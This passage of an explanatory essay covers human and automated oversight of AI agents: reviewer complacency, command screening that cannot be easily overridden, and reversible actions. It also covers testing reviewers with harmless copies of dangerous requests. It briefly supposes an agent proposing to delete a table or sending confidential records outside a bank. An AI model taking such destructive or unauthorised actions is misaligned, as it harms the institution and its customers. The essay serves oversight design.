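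Reviewers can each become less careful when they share the job with a second person or a second check, as the pairs of students in Skitka's simulator suggest. Combining a person with an automated check is most promising when each does a different job. The automated check can screen the stream of commands, without giving the user an easy way to override a block. The person can decide the few questions that depend on what they want, such as whether an outside auditor should get a particular file, after seeing a plain description of the actions' combined effect. A compliance agent should probably always ask a person before sending customer records outside the bank.

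Limits on what an agent can do help even when nobody notices the danger. Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them give agents more freedom. In more than half the answers, developers wanted agents whose actions were bounded, observable or reversible. If a deleted table is easy to restore, it matters less that the agent wrongly proposed deleting it and a person approved. Actions that can't be reversed, such as sending out confidential data, most deserve a person's time.

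An institution that uses both an automated check and a human reviewer can measure what the reviewer contributes by inserting harmless copies of dangerous requests that the check has already allowed. Testing the reviewer on requests the check would have blocked reveals little about whether the reviewer is needed. If reviewers catch 5% of the dangerous requests that get past the check, as Anthropic's testers did, the institution would do better to have them review fewer decisions or work on making more actions reversible.
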